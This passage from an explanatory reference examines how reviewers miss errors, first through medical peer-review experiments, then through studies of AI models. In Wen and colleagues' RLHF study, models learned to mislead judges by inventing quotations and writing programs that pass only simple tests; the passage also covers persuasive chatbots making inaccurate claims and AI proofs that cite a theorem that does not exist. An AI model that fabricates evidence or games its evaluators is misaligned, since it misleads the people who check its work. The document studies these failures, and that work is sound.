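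Here too, it is too optimistic to assume that a reviewer catches each error independently of the others. In the eight-error experiment, where reviewers found about a quarter of the errors, that assumption implies that about 10% of them would find none. In fact, 16% found none, which suggests that some reviewers read much less carefully than others, or knew less about the methods.

Extra reviewers help, though perhaps not by much. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of noticing each of the nine errors, together they would find an average of 5.7. But some errors are harder to see. If 70% of reviewers noticed each of three obvious errors and only 8% noticed each of the other six, the average reviewer would still find 2.6, but three reviewers together would find only 4.2, because they would mostly report the same obvious ones. The prominence of biased randomisation in all three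 *BMJ* papers suggests that real reviewers are closer to this second case.

In all of these experiments, the researchers altered a method or a number and left the surrounding prose mostly unchanged. They did not try to hide the errors, so the results apply to faulty work that has not been optimised to persuade.

### The same study presented differently

Some of the *BMJ* reviewers searched the literature and found that the papers came from published articles. A few took this as a sign that the papers must be good. Others realised that somebody had tampered with the test papers and looked harder for errors.

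Other experiments keep a study's content fixed and change how it looks or who seems to have written it. These changes can't affect whether the study is sound, so they must cause any difference in how reviewers judge its soundness. The researchers therefore don't need to know whether the study is sound.

Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010), in *Testing for the presence of positive-outcome bias in peer review*, wrote two versions of a report on a randomised trial, one in which the treatment made a difference and one in which it did not. They sent each reviewer for two orthopaedic journals one of the versions, and 210 returned a review. Of those who read the positive version, 97% recommended publication, compared with 80% of those who read the other. Reviewers of the positive version also found fewer errors (0.41 on average, compared with 0.85) and scored the methods higher (8.2 out of 10,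 compared with 7.5), although the two methods sections were identical, as the European Association of Science Editors points out in its summary.

An editor could defend the difference in recommendations, since a treatment that works may interest readers more than one that doesn't, but that doesn't justify the difference in methods scores. The difference in errors is partly defensible, because when a trial finds nothing, reviewers have reason to ask whether it was too small or too badly run to find anything. But a badly run trial can also produce a positive result, and the reviewers seem to have looked less hard for that. Greiffenhagen's mathematicians similarly slowed down for results that looked too strong and skimmed those that looked plausible.

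In Emerson's experiment, 20% of reviewers withheld a recommendation to publish when the result was negative, and 3% did when it was positive. The positive result therefore removed about 17 of every 20 refusals to recommend publication. By comparison, in the bias calculation at the beginning of this reference, good prose reversed a quarter of the rejections a reviewer would otherwise have made. Emerson's figures come from one manuscript that most reviewers liked in either version, and the effect may well be smaller where reviewers have stronger objections.

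Reviewers' comments on real trial manuscripts show less of this pattern. Reviewers' criticisms did not differ significantly when results were negative, except in their comments on whether the conclusion was appropriate. They did find fewer faults in the design and statistics of industry-backed trials. That could be a bias in favour of professional presentation, or companies may run better trials, and comments on real submissions can't show which explanation is right.

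The name on a paper can affect reviewers' judgement more than its main finding does. Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior author's. The laureate's name also made researchers more willing to review the paper.

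Showing the laureate's name cut rejections by about half compared with anonymous review. In the running example, 30% of submissions are correct. Suppose a famous name halved rejections there for correct and incorrect papers alike. The acceptance rate would rise from 0.8 to 0.9 for correct papers and from 0.2 to 0.6 for incorrect ones, so the share of accepted papers that are correct would fall from 63% to 39%. The drop is much smaller if famous authors are nearly always right, which is also the best excuse for the mathematicians who read their papers less carefully. But that doesn't explain why reviewers would treat the junior author's name as a reason to reject, unless they thought it was evidence of a weaker paper.

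Hiding authors' names doesn't make reviewers better at finding errors. In the eight-error experiment, Godlee and colleagues hid the authors' identities from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports. The groups found between 1.7 and 2.1 errors on average, with no significant difference. Reviewers who didn't know the authors were less likely to recommend rejection, with an odds ratio of 0.5, which would lower a 50% chance of recommending rejection to 33%. The estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been almost no effect. Hiding the laureate's name had the opposite effect, which is not surprising, since most authors don't have a Nobel prize to sway reviewers in their favour. Blinding is also hard to achieve. In larger studies from the same period it worked in only about half to two thirds of cases, and in the rest the reviewers presumably recognised the work.

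A surface cue may also be in the text itself. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology. He added a sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts, where it made no sense. Participants tended to rate the research as better when its abstract included the equation. Those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not show this effect.

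These participants were rating abstracts online and had no responsibility for the result, so the experiment is weak evidence about journal reviewers. It does suggest that people who aren't used to equations are more at risk of being misled by them. They may assume that the difficulty is their own fault, like the mathematician who blamed himself when he couldn't follow a famous author's proof, whereas someone used to equations can check what the symbols mean and find that they mean nothing. Reviewers often have to judge papers that combine several specialities, and outside their own they are closer to Eriksson's sociologists than to his scientists. Authors can easily add other cues of this kind by polishing a paper with a language model.

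### Training reviewers

If reviewers miss errors because they lack skill, training should help. After the first paper in the *BMJ* trial, Schroter and colleagues invited one group of reviewers to a full-day workshop, posted a self-taught package to another, and gave a control group no training. The workshop and package both covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. More than 80% of those who attended the workshop or used the package expected their reviews to improve.

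Two to three months later, on the second paper, the control group found an average of 2.13 major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the self-taught group 3.14. Trained reviewers therefore found about one more of the nine errors than untrained reviewers did. The self-taught group's reviews also scored 0.29 higher than the control group's on a five-point quality scale, but the team had decided before the trial that a gain of less than 0.4 wouldn't matter to an editor. Six months later the trained groups still found slightly more errors, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups at the start.

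Training had a clearer effect on recommendations. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, against 76% of the controls. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, against 74% of the controls.

If every recommendation other than rejection counts as an acceptance, the training package cut the false acceptance rate on the second paper from 24% to 8%. But the trial contained no sound papers, so it can't show whether the package also changed how often reviewers accepted those. A reviewer who had learned to reject everything would have had a perfect record. The trained reviewers did find more errors on the second paper, so they had probably learned more than to be suspicious. By the third paper, though, the evidence that they were better at finding errors was weaker than the evidence that they were stricter.

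A later review by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found ten randomised studies of training for journal and grant reviewers in a search that ended in April 2022. It concluded that training may help reviewers detect slightly more errors. Emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably have little or no effect on how complete the published reports are.

Reviewers may also miss errors because editors rarely ask them to look. In a survey, 203 people who had reviewed randomised trials rated assessing the risk of bias as the most important part of the job, but only 5% of editors clearly requested it. Journals can also recruit someone with the right skills. In another randomised experiment, adding a statistical reviewer raised the quality of manuscripts by 5.5 points on a standard scale, whereas suggesting a reporting guideline to the reviewers raised it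 by 0.9, which could have been chance. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* says that an extra review based entirely on reporting guidelines might bring small improvements, though the trial it cites was not conclusive.

### What a checklist catches and what it costs

In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) tested a stricter approach than a reminder, which leaves reviewers free to read as they always have. The reviewer's only task was to complete a checklist. They recruited 119 junior researchers, mostly physicians, who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. After online training, each checked one manuscript using COBPeer, a tool that covers eight items from CONSORT, the standard list of what a trial report should contain. The tool divides each item into points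 that reviewers mark as present or missing. For a ninth check, reviewers compared the trial's primary outcome, the main result it set out to measure, with the one in its public registration.

All 119 manuscripts had gone through ordinary review at one of 24 journals, with an average of 2.5 reviewers each. Pairs of experienced systematic reviewers, who combine the results of many trials, assessed the same manuscripts to provide the ground truth. Across the nine items, they found 421 cases of inadequate reporting and 650 of adequate reporting.

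The junior researchers flagged 352 of the 421 inadequate items, and the journals' reviewers flagged 80. But the juniors also raised more false alarms, flagging 241 of the 650 adequate items compared with 131 for the journals' reviewers. If leaving an item unflagged counts as accepting it, the figures from Chauvin and colleagues convert to true and false acceptance rates. Here are the overall rates and those for six of the nine items:

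| Item | Junior researchers: true acceptance | Junior researchers: false acceptance | Ordinary review: true acceptance | Ordinary review: false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine items | 63% | 16% | 80% | 81% |
| Trial registration | 95% | 11% | 88% | 89% |
| How the random sequence was made | 85% | 24% | 77% | 66% |
| Concealment of the next allocation | 72% | 18% | 88% | 92% |
| Flow of participants through the trial | 21% | 8% | 79% | 82% |
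| Harms | 8% | 3% | 75% | 90% |
| Switched primary outcome | 77% | 39% | 98% | 89% |

Overall, ordinary review accepted adequate and inadequate items at almost the same rate, so an editor could learn almost nothing about an item from the lack of a flag. Of the items that ordinary review left unflagged, 60% were adequate, compared with 61% of all items. Of the items that the junior researchers left unflagged, 86% were adequate.

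The comparison puts the journals' reviewers at a disadvantage, because they had a whole paper to assess and were not told to check these nine items. A reviewer who didn't mention trial registration may not have thought about it. In their favour, all the journals endorsed CONSORT, and the researchers credited ordinary review with a flag if even one of a paper's reviewers had raised it. The experiment shows fairly clearly that ordinary review doesn't check these items adequately, but not how well the same reviewers would check them with the tool.

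The junior researchers did best on trial registration, which involves looking for a registration number and a few other details. On harms, meaning the side effects of a treatment, they flagged 97% of the inadequate reports but also 92% of the adequate ones. Their false acceptance rate was only 3% because they accepted almost no reports.

Many of these false alarms came from a difference in standards. The tool counted an item as incomplete if a single point was missing, while the systematic reviewers did so only if the omission would be a real obstacle to using the trial. When Chauvin and colleagues asked the systematic reviewers to recheck the 372 false alarms from both groups, they changed their minds about only eight. The junior researchers had often seen a real omission that the systematic reviewers considered unimportant, much as Weber's mathematicians all saw the gap in a student's proof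 but disagreed about whether it mattered.

Per manuscript, the tool produced about two false alarms and missed 0.6 problems, while ordinary review produced 1.1 false alarms and missed 2.9 problems. Whether catching more problems justifies the extra false alarms depends on what editors do with the flags. If a flag leads only to a request for more detail, a false alarm means the author has to write a few more sentences, and the tool is clearly better. The flags would be a terrible basis for rejection, because if the nine judgements were independent, a manuscript with adequate reporting on every item would receive no flags only about once in 700 times.

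A checklist offers some protection against persuasion because the reviewer has to answer the same questions however well the paper reads. But most of these questions are about what the authors wrote, so authors who know the list can satisfy it without changing the study. For example, they can write that the allocation was concealed when it wasn't.

Comparing the primary outcome with the registration is harder to get around, because rewriting the paper can't change the registration. Researchers who measure several outcomes can make a disappointing trial look successful by presenting whichever came out best as the planned primary outcome. A reviewer who reads only the manuscript has little chance of noticing. Ordinary review caught four of the 36 manuscripts in which the primary outcome had changed, while the junior researchers, who had instructions to look up the registration, caught 22.

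## Language models trained on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with rewards that stood in for human approval, then asked people to judge the models' work from before and after the training. The work came from two tasks with answer keys, so the researchers could count how often the judges accepted wrong work. The study came closer to testing review of work optimised to persuade than the medical manuscript studies did, because nobody had tried to hide the errors in those manuscripts.

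### Two tasks and three rewards

In one task, the model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. Panels of three to five people with no time limit had already decided which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs to solve difficult algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

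People are too slow and expensive to score every output in this kind of training, so a reward model trained on human judgements does the scoring. For the passages, Wen and colleagues used two reward models in separate runs. One learned from about 8,500 human verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other from about 38,700 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two chatbots and choose the better reply.

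For programs, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule to imitate the verdicts. In a pilot study, human judges had run each program on an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set. The rule's results correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between judges (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with human verdicts at 0.49, so the judges' approval depended more on whether a program passed two easy tests than on whether it worked.

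The two models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. Before the reward training, the researchers fine-tuned one to imitate human answers and arguments and the other to imitate correct programs.

### Who judged, and for how long

For the passages, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance marketplace Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Each judge could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or perhaps 3,700 words. Reading that much takes about 15 minutes, so the judges had to search for the relevant part.

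Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, which were written in Python. All ten had experience with the language. They had ten minutes per program, during which they could write tests and run the code.

The judges were hurried, but they were probably better at judging than the anonymous visitors whose ratings often train commercial models. The researchers hired 45 people for the passages and 20 for the programs, kept only those who did well enough in a practice round, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The judges didn't know which version of a model had produced an output, and none saw the same question twice.

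### What happened to the verdicts

Training made the judges approve more of the models' work, although correctness barely changed. All figures here are percentages except the change in approval, which is in percentage points:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
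| Passages, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, reward for two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Wen and colleagues report, in the summary published by the machine learning conference ICLR, that false acceptance rose "by 24.1%" for passages and 18.3% for programs. These are percentage-point increases, from 41.0% to 65.1% for passages and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. Both rates rose by about 60% in relative terms.

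The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the rise. In the first passages run, the judges' final choice between two answers was wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

For programs, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points and the judges' error rate by 14.4. If correctness hardly changed, nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to incorrect programs, so the true acceptance rate stayed about the same while the false acceptance rate rose. In the running example, where 30% of submissions are correct and the reviewer accepts 80% of those, the same rise would lower the share of accepted work that is correct from 54% to 42%.

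Error rates rose for 71% of the judges in the first passages run, 76% in the second, and nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible judges could not have produced these results. The judges also kept trying, using the full three minutes on passages from both versions. On programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's work.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false acceptance rate rose much less. The harm therefore seems to come from rewarding something other than correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself.

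### What the trained models wrote

Both versions of the passages model invented evidence. Before training, the invented evidence was often nonsensical or irrelevant, and some arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the invented quotations and statistics supported the chosen answer, and each argument defended the same answer throughout. The model's mistakes about cause and effect were also harder to spot. One judge cited the statistics in an argument as a reason to agree with it, but the model had made them up.

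The trained model often wrote incorrect programs that passed all of a judge's three to five tests, whereas the original model's incorrect programs typically failed the first. Its incorrect programs were also harder to read, with more tangled branching and fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job). Judges who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

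In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but it was laid out so clearly that its error was easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a classifier applied to a model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. On the model trained for approval, the classifier did little better than chance. They concluded that models deliberately trained to mislead are a poor substitute for models that become misleading by accident, as they believed theirs had.

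### The reanalysis

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that belief. They had planned to build on the study, but when they reran its code for the passages task, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model supplied with the code answered B in 88.5% of cases.

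The code turned out to cut each passage to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before passing it to the model being trained. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the cut passages with the full ones, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the cut passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A model that can't work out the answer can still earn more reward by arguing better for a guess.

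The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument but none of the passage, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. Chandna and colleagues say that the paper doesn't mention these restrictions. A table in its appendix does list the reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them, but few readers would have guessed the other restrictions from the phrase "standard RLHF pipeline".

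The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off the end of roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues think this could explain part of the effect on programs, but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

They reran one of the three experiments, the passages task with the Chatbot Arena reward, without human judges. With the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, which required Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take in longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

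In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but withheld the passages as before. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern disappeared even though the passages were still missing, so the new model or the new instructions must have contributed. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in their summary that the missing information entirely explains the pattern. They didn't test the model and the instructions separately, but argue that the original result is fragile whichever was responsible.

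They agree that, in theory, rewarding human approval clearly creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback, and they find the risk plausible for future models. But they argue that the faulty set-up probably inflated the effect, and that it reveals little about how often ordinary training produces misleading models.

### The reply, and what remains

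Wen and colleagues replied in a version of the reanalysis that Chandna and colleagues (2025) posted on the forum LessWrong. They said the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because real raters don't have time to check a long text against every answer. They added that popular training software often cuts texts short, and companies with less computing power may still depend on this. They had not instructed the models to deceive people or explicitly rewarded deception. They stand by their claim but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

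The first author also pointed to an earlier experiment on debate between AI systems, in which human judges hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, including a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

The reply is right that hurried raters miss things. But even a hurried rater can look up a quotation, as the judges in Wen's study could, whereas the reward model had no way to do so. A developer who wanted correct answers would also let the model read the passage. The passages result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The programming result is stronger evidence, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward depended on what the program did when it ran. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment.

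The passages result is more useful as evidence about judges. A reward model without access to the passage can't reward correctness, so these runs were close to pure optimisation for persuasiveness. The human judges did have the passage, but their false acceptance rate still rose by about 24 points in both runs. The training set-up can't explain that failure, although it may have affected its size. A model given the whole passage might have found better evidence for its wrong answers, or given fewer wrong answers.

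Chandna and colleagues also did not show the new arguments from the rerun to human judges, so they did not measure the false acceptance rate. The corrected model still got 28% of questions wrong, and its arguments for those answers may or may not have become more convincing.

Even if they had, readers could have been better off overall. Suppose judges accept 80% of correct answers throughout. Before training in Wen's second passages run, 49% of answers were correct and the false acceptance rate was 47%, so 62% of accepted answers would be correct. If accuracy rose to 72% and the false acceptance rate to 70%, the share of accepted answers that are correct would rise to 75%, but judges would catch a smaller proportion of wrong answers.

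### Persuading the public

Wen and colleagues studied persuasion as a side effect. Hackenburg and colleagues pursued it directly in their 2025 experiments on political chatbots, later published in *Science*, by selecting the replies that a trained model predicted would change minds. The participants were 76,977 British adults, recruited online, who rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation. The statements covered 707 issues. The researchers could not mark agreement with a political statement as right or wrong, so they could only check the facts that the chatbots cited.

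Selecting replies in this way had only a small effect on accuracy, but other ways of making chatbots persuasive had larger effects. Chatbots told to provide facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than those simply told to persuade. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The same version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers attribute these differences to OpenAI's later training because they believe the two versions are the same size.

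Persuasiveness and accuracy sometimes increase together. Among open models that the researchers had trained identically for conversation, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and had no clear effect on persuasion. As in Wen's experiments, the result depends on which differences between outputs the training rewards.

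Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Someone checking every claim would therefore have about four times as many to look up, and roughly six or seven would be inaccurate instead of one.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders, the experts of the title. The people they tried to persuade were again members of the public recruited online. In three of the four experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, without being told whether their partner was human. The researchers instructed existing models to persuade by providing information,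 and did not train them further.

The chatbots moved opinion by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the issues, been paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chatbot raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

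The chatbots' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the chatbots to the debaters' length and speed, the chatbots did no better than coached debaters. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Participants were very poor at noticing when these claims were false. Their sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were also associated with about equal persuasion. However, nobody had asked or paid the participants to look for errors, so they had less reason to check than Wen's judges did.

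Five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A reviewer who can wait before deciding might benefit from this fading, but people also forget good arguments.

### From hurried judges to referees

None of these experiments trained a model to persuade expert reviewers and then checked the experts' verdicts against known correct answers. Any conclusion about referees is therefore an extrapolation from people who had less knowledge, less time and fewer ways to check the arguments.

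Time is the most obvious difference. Wen's readers had three minutes, while Greiffenhagen's mathematicians reported spending eight to ten hours on an average paper. A referee can also reread a page, which should weaken an advantage that comes from fast, long messages. But papers are long too, and ten hours on a 50-page paper is 12 minutes a page, about what Wen's programmers had for one program.

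Knowledge should help more. Weber's mathematicians all rejected his flawed proof because they could work out whether the key step was true. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the chatbots' advantage over human persuaders was also smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0). This is only weak evidence about referees, because the participants were members of the public and the figures compare two kinds of persuader rather than measuring how far either moved people. And the *BMJ*'s reviewers still missed most of the planted errors, despite having relevant expertise and three weeks.

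Of these judges, Wen's programmers are the most like referees. They had relevant skills, and they could run the program instead of trusting how it looked. This seems to have helped, as their false acceptance rate was lower than the readers' both before and after the model was trained. But their rate still rose by 18 points. Testing a program on one's own examples is much like looking for a counterexample to a step in a proof, one of the checks that depend least on an author's prose.

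The check failed because it was predictable. The judges wrote a few simple tests, the training rewarded programs that passed a few simple tests, and the resulting programs passed tests that the model had never seen. A false step in a proof could survive a mathematician's small examples in the same way, however well or badly the author wrote. Polished prose is therefore only part of what an expert needs to worry about. (Training for checkability instead rewards solutions whose errors a checker can find.)

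The habits that make refereeing efficient are also predictable. Referees tend to skip lemmas that look routine, for example, and slow down where the argument suddenly becomes vague. If training rewarded papers that referees passed, it would favour papers that are evenly detailed and have any errors in the parts that look routine. This could happen without anyone intending it, just as Wen's model learned to avoid the slips that programmers look for first without being instructed to.

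Experts have some protections that Wen's judges lacked. They know many checks, so an argument optimised to pass one may fail another. A referee who can't follow a step can ask the author, as Katz did with Wiles, and a few rounds of questions may expose an invented reason. Journals can also reject a proof that nobody has refuted, whereas Wen's judges had to decide within minutes. How much these protections would reduce a rise of 18 or 24 points is unknown.

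One obstacle to finding out is the amount of expert time it would take. The reward model in Wen's first run with passages learned from about 8,500 verdicts. If each verdict were a referee report that took eight hours, the total would be 68,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work. But Wen's programming experiment replaced human verdicts during training with a rough rule based on how the judges worked. Researchers could write a similar rule from what referees say about their own reading, and use referees only for the final test. A test as large as Wen's, with 250 problems and two versions of each answer, would still take about 4,000 hours if every verdict took eight. Shorter arguments would take less time to review, but they would also give referees less opportunity to skip pages.

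## Mathematicians refereeing AI proofs in First Proof

First Proof is a series of tests in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems and judge the resulting proofs. Someone has already solved each problem but not published the solution, so the systems can't look it up. The judges are specialists with hours to spend on each proof, so they resemble journal referees much more than Wen's hurried judges did.

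### The first batch

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten lemmas, smaller theorems that they had proved on the way to larger results. They released their own proofs just over a week later. Anyone could enter with any system, and nobody formally graded the entries. In the organisers' own tests, AI systems produced a confident proof of every lemma, but only two of the ten were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

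OpenAI combined its newest internal models with feedback from human experts, and believed six of its ten solutions were probably right. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. Other submissions had also looked credible at first, but experts began questioning them almost as soon as the official proofs came out. One likely reason is that an official proof shows readers where the hard step is. Scientific American called most of the submissions "very convincing nonsense", though experts had not yet had time to vet them properly.

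Moskowitz's later article, *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, gives a more favourable tally, with AI systems between them solving at least six of the ten problems. But the organisers had found some solutions nearly impossible to check, and they couldn't always tell how much of the work a human had done.

### How the second batch worked

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited referees (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Mathematicians contributed ten problems from different fields, each with a proof of at most eight pages that another expert had checked. The contributors also tried their problems on several commercial models, with a limit of 30 minutes, and no model solved any of the ten. This selection made the problems harder for AI than a random sample of lemmas, so the share of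 correct solutions doesn't generalise to ordinary research.

The organisers tested four systems. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to draft, check and improve solutions. ProofCouncil, built by a team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and UCLA's harness both relied mainly on the model behind ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, while Princeton's harness, Momus, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Repeated errors in OpenAI's service left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6, so there were 39 solutions to judge.

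The contributors suggested referees, and the organisers confirmed 30, three for each problem. They met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. The editors gave each system an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, to hide its identity. They assigned two or three referees to each solution, depending on how intricate it looked. Referees could ask each other clarifying mathematical questions but had to reach their own judgements.

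That makes between 78 and 117 reports. If the referees worked two eight-hour days, they had roughly four to six hours for each. Solutions could be at most 12 pages, so the referees would have had at least 20 minutes a page.

Each solution received one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. When some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones, the editors told them to imagine a mathematician in the field fixing any error or gap in the solution. The revisions were minor if the referee was so confident in that person's fix that nobody would need to review it. Otherwise they were major, or the solution deserved rejection.

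This rule is close to corrigibility, the looser standard of proof, and has the same weakness. Reviewers applying it might have asked for only minor revisions even to Weber's flawed proof about primes.

The editors also told referees not to grade a comprehensible, correct solution below minor revisions, however badly it was written or referenced. This limited how much bad writing could lower a correct proof's grade, but referees could still grade an incorrect proof too highly because it was well written.

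### The results

After reading the reports, the editors gave each solution a single verdict:

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
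| 5. Stochastic equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | No solution | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and they covered seven of the ten problems. Problems 8 and 10 each had at least one solution that referees thought an expert could repair with substantial work. No solution made much progress on problem 4. Momus did worst, though its developers reported that technical faults had corrupted several of its runs.

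A solution could pass even if a journal would not have accepted it. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 2 followed, line by line in places, a published paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. It reused his terms and even the letters he had chosen as labels, but never cited him. Abouzaid and colleagues write that it would probably have been rejected immediately if a human had submitted it. It still received a verdict of minor revisions because the mathematics was correct. The UCLA solution to problem 7 also passed, although its referees agreed that it was too poorly written to publish.

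### A theorem that wasn't in the paper

Problem 4 concerns maps from one four-dimensional box to another that do not enlarge areas. The task is to prove that, under certain conditions, the first box can't be too small compared with the second. Larry Guth set the problem, which he took from an unpublished paper of his.

ChatGPT's solution contained a "Quoted Theorem" that it attributed to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, but that paper has no such statement. The quoted theorem was essentially the one the problem asked for, so the solution, in one referee's words, "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated". All three referees caught this.

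A reader who checked every deduction but trusted the reference would have found nothing wrong. The solution had much the same fault as the student argument that assumed its own conclusion, which Weber's mathematicians all rejected, but here the assumption was presented as a cited result. The citation was a strong surface cue because it gave an exact proposition number in a real paper by the mathematician who set the problem. But a referee could easily check it by opening the paper, and had reason to be suspicious even before doing so, because the problem would hardly have been worth setting if the result had been in print.

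### Two lemmas that would have proved too much

Problem 3 is easier to state. Suppose some weights add up to 1, and each is kept independently with probability p. The problem is to find the values of p for which the kept weights total p or more with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. The value 0.4 fails, for example. With three equal weights, at least two must be kept to reach a total of 0.4, and the chance of that is about 35%, less than the required 40%.

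The contributors had proved the inequality only for values of p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They thought it might hold up to 1/3, but warned that proving this could be about as hard as fully settling a conjecture that has been partly open for almost 40 years. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT both produced supposed proofs for the whole range.

Each of these proofs rested on two lemmas presented as consequences of published work. The referees could not find the lemmas in the cited sources, and neither solution explained how to derive them. The referees constructed an explicit counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas. They also noticed that a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would imply a form of another open conjecture. The rest of ChatGPT's argument was straightforward and seemed correct.

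These checks hardly depend on how well the author writes. The referees looked up the sources, tested a claim on a case they chose themselves, and asked what else would be true if the claim were true. The last check is a more precise version of the suspicion Greiffenhagen's interviewees felt when a result looked too strong for its methods.

The UCLA harness and ChatGPT used the same underlying model, which may be why they went wrong in such similar ways. ProofCouncil's more modest solution gave counterexamples for the values above 1/3 where the inequality fails, and proved the inequality for two families of fractions. Its treatment of one family appeared to be new, and all three referees recommended minor revisions.

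### "Everywhere" and "almost everywhere"

The hardest of these faults to see was in ChatGPT's solution to problem 5. The problem concerns a curve that spreads out like heat while random noise disturbs it, with an extra push wherever its height is zero. Such a process may settle into a statistical equilibrium in the long run, and the task was to prove or disprove that it has at most one such equilibrium.

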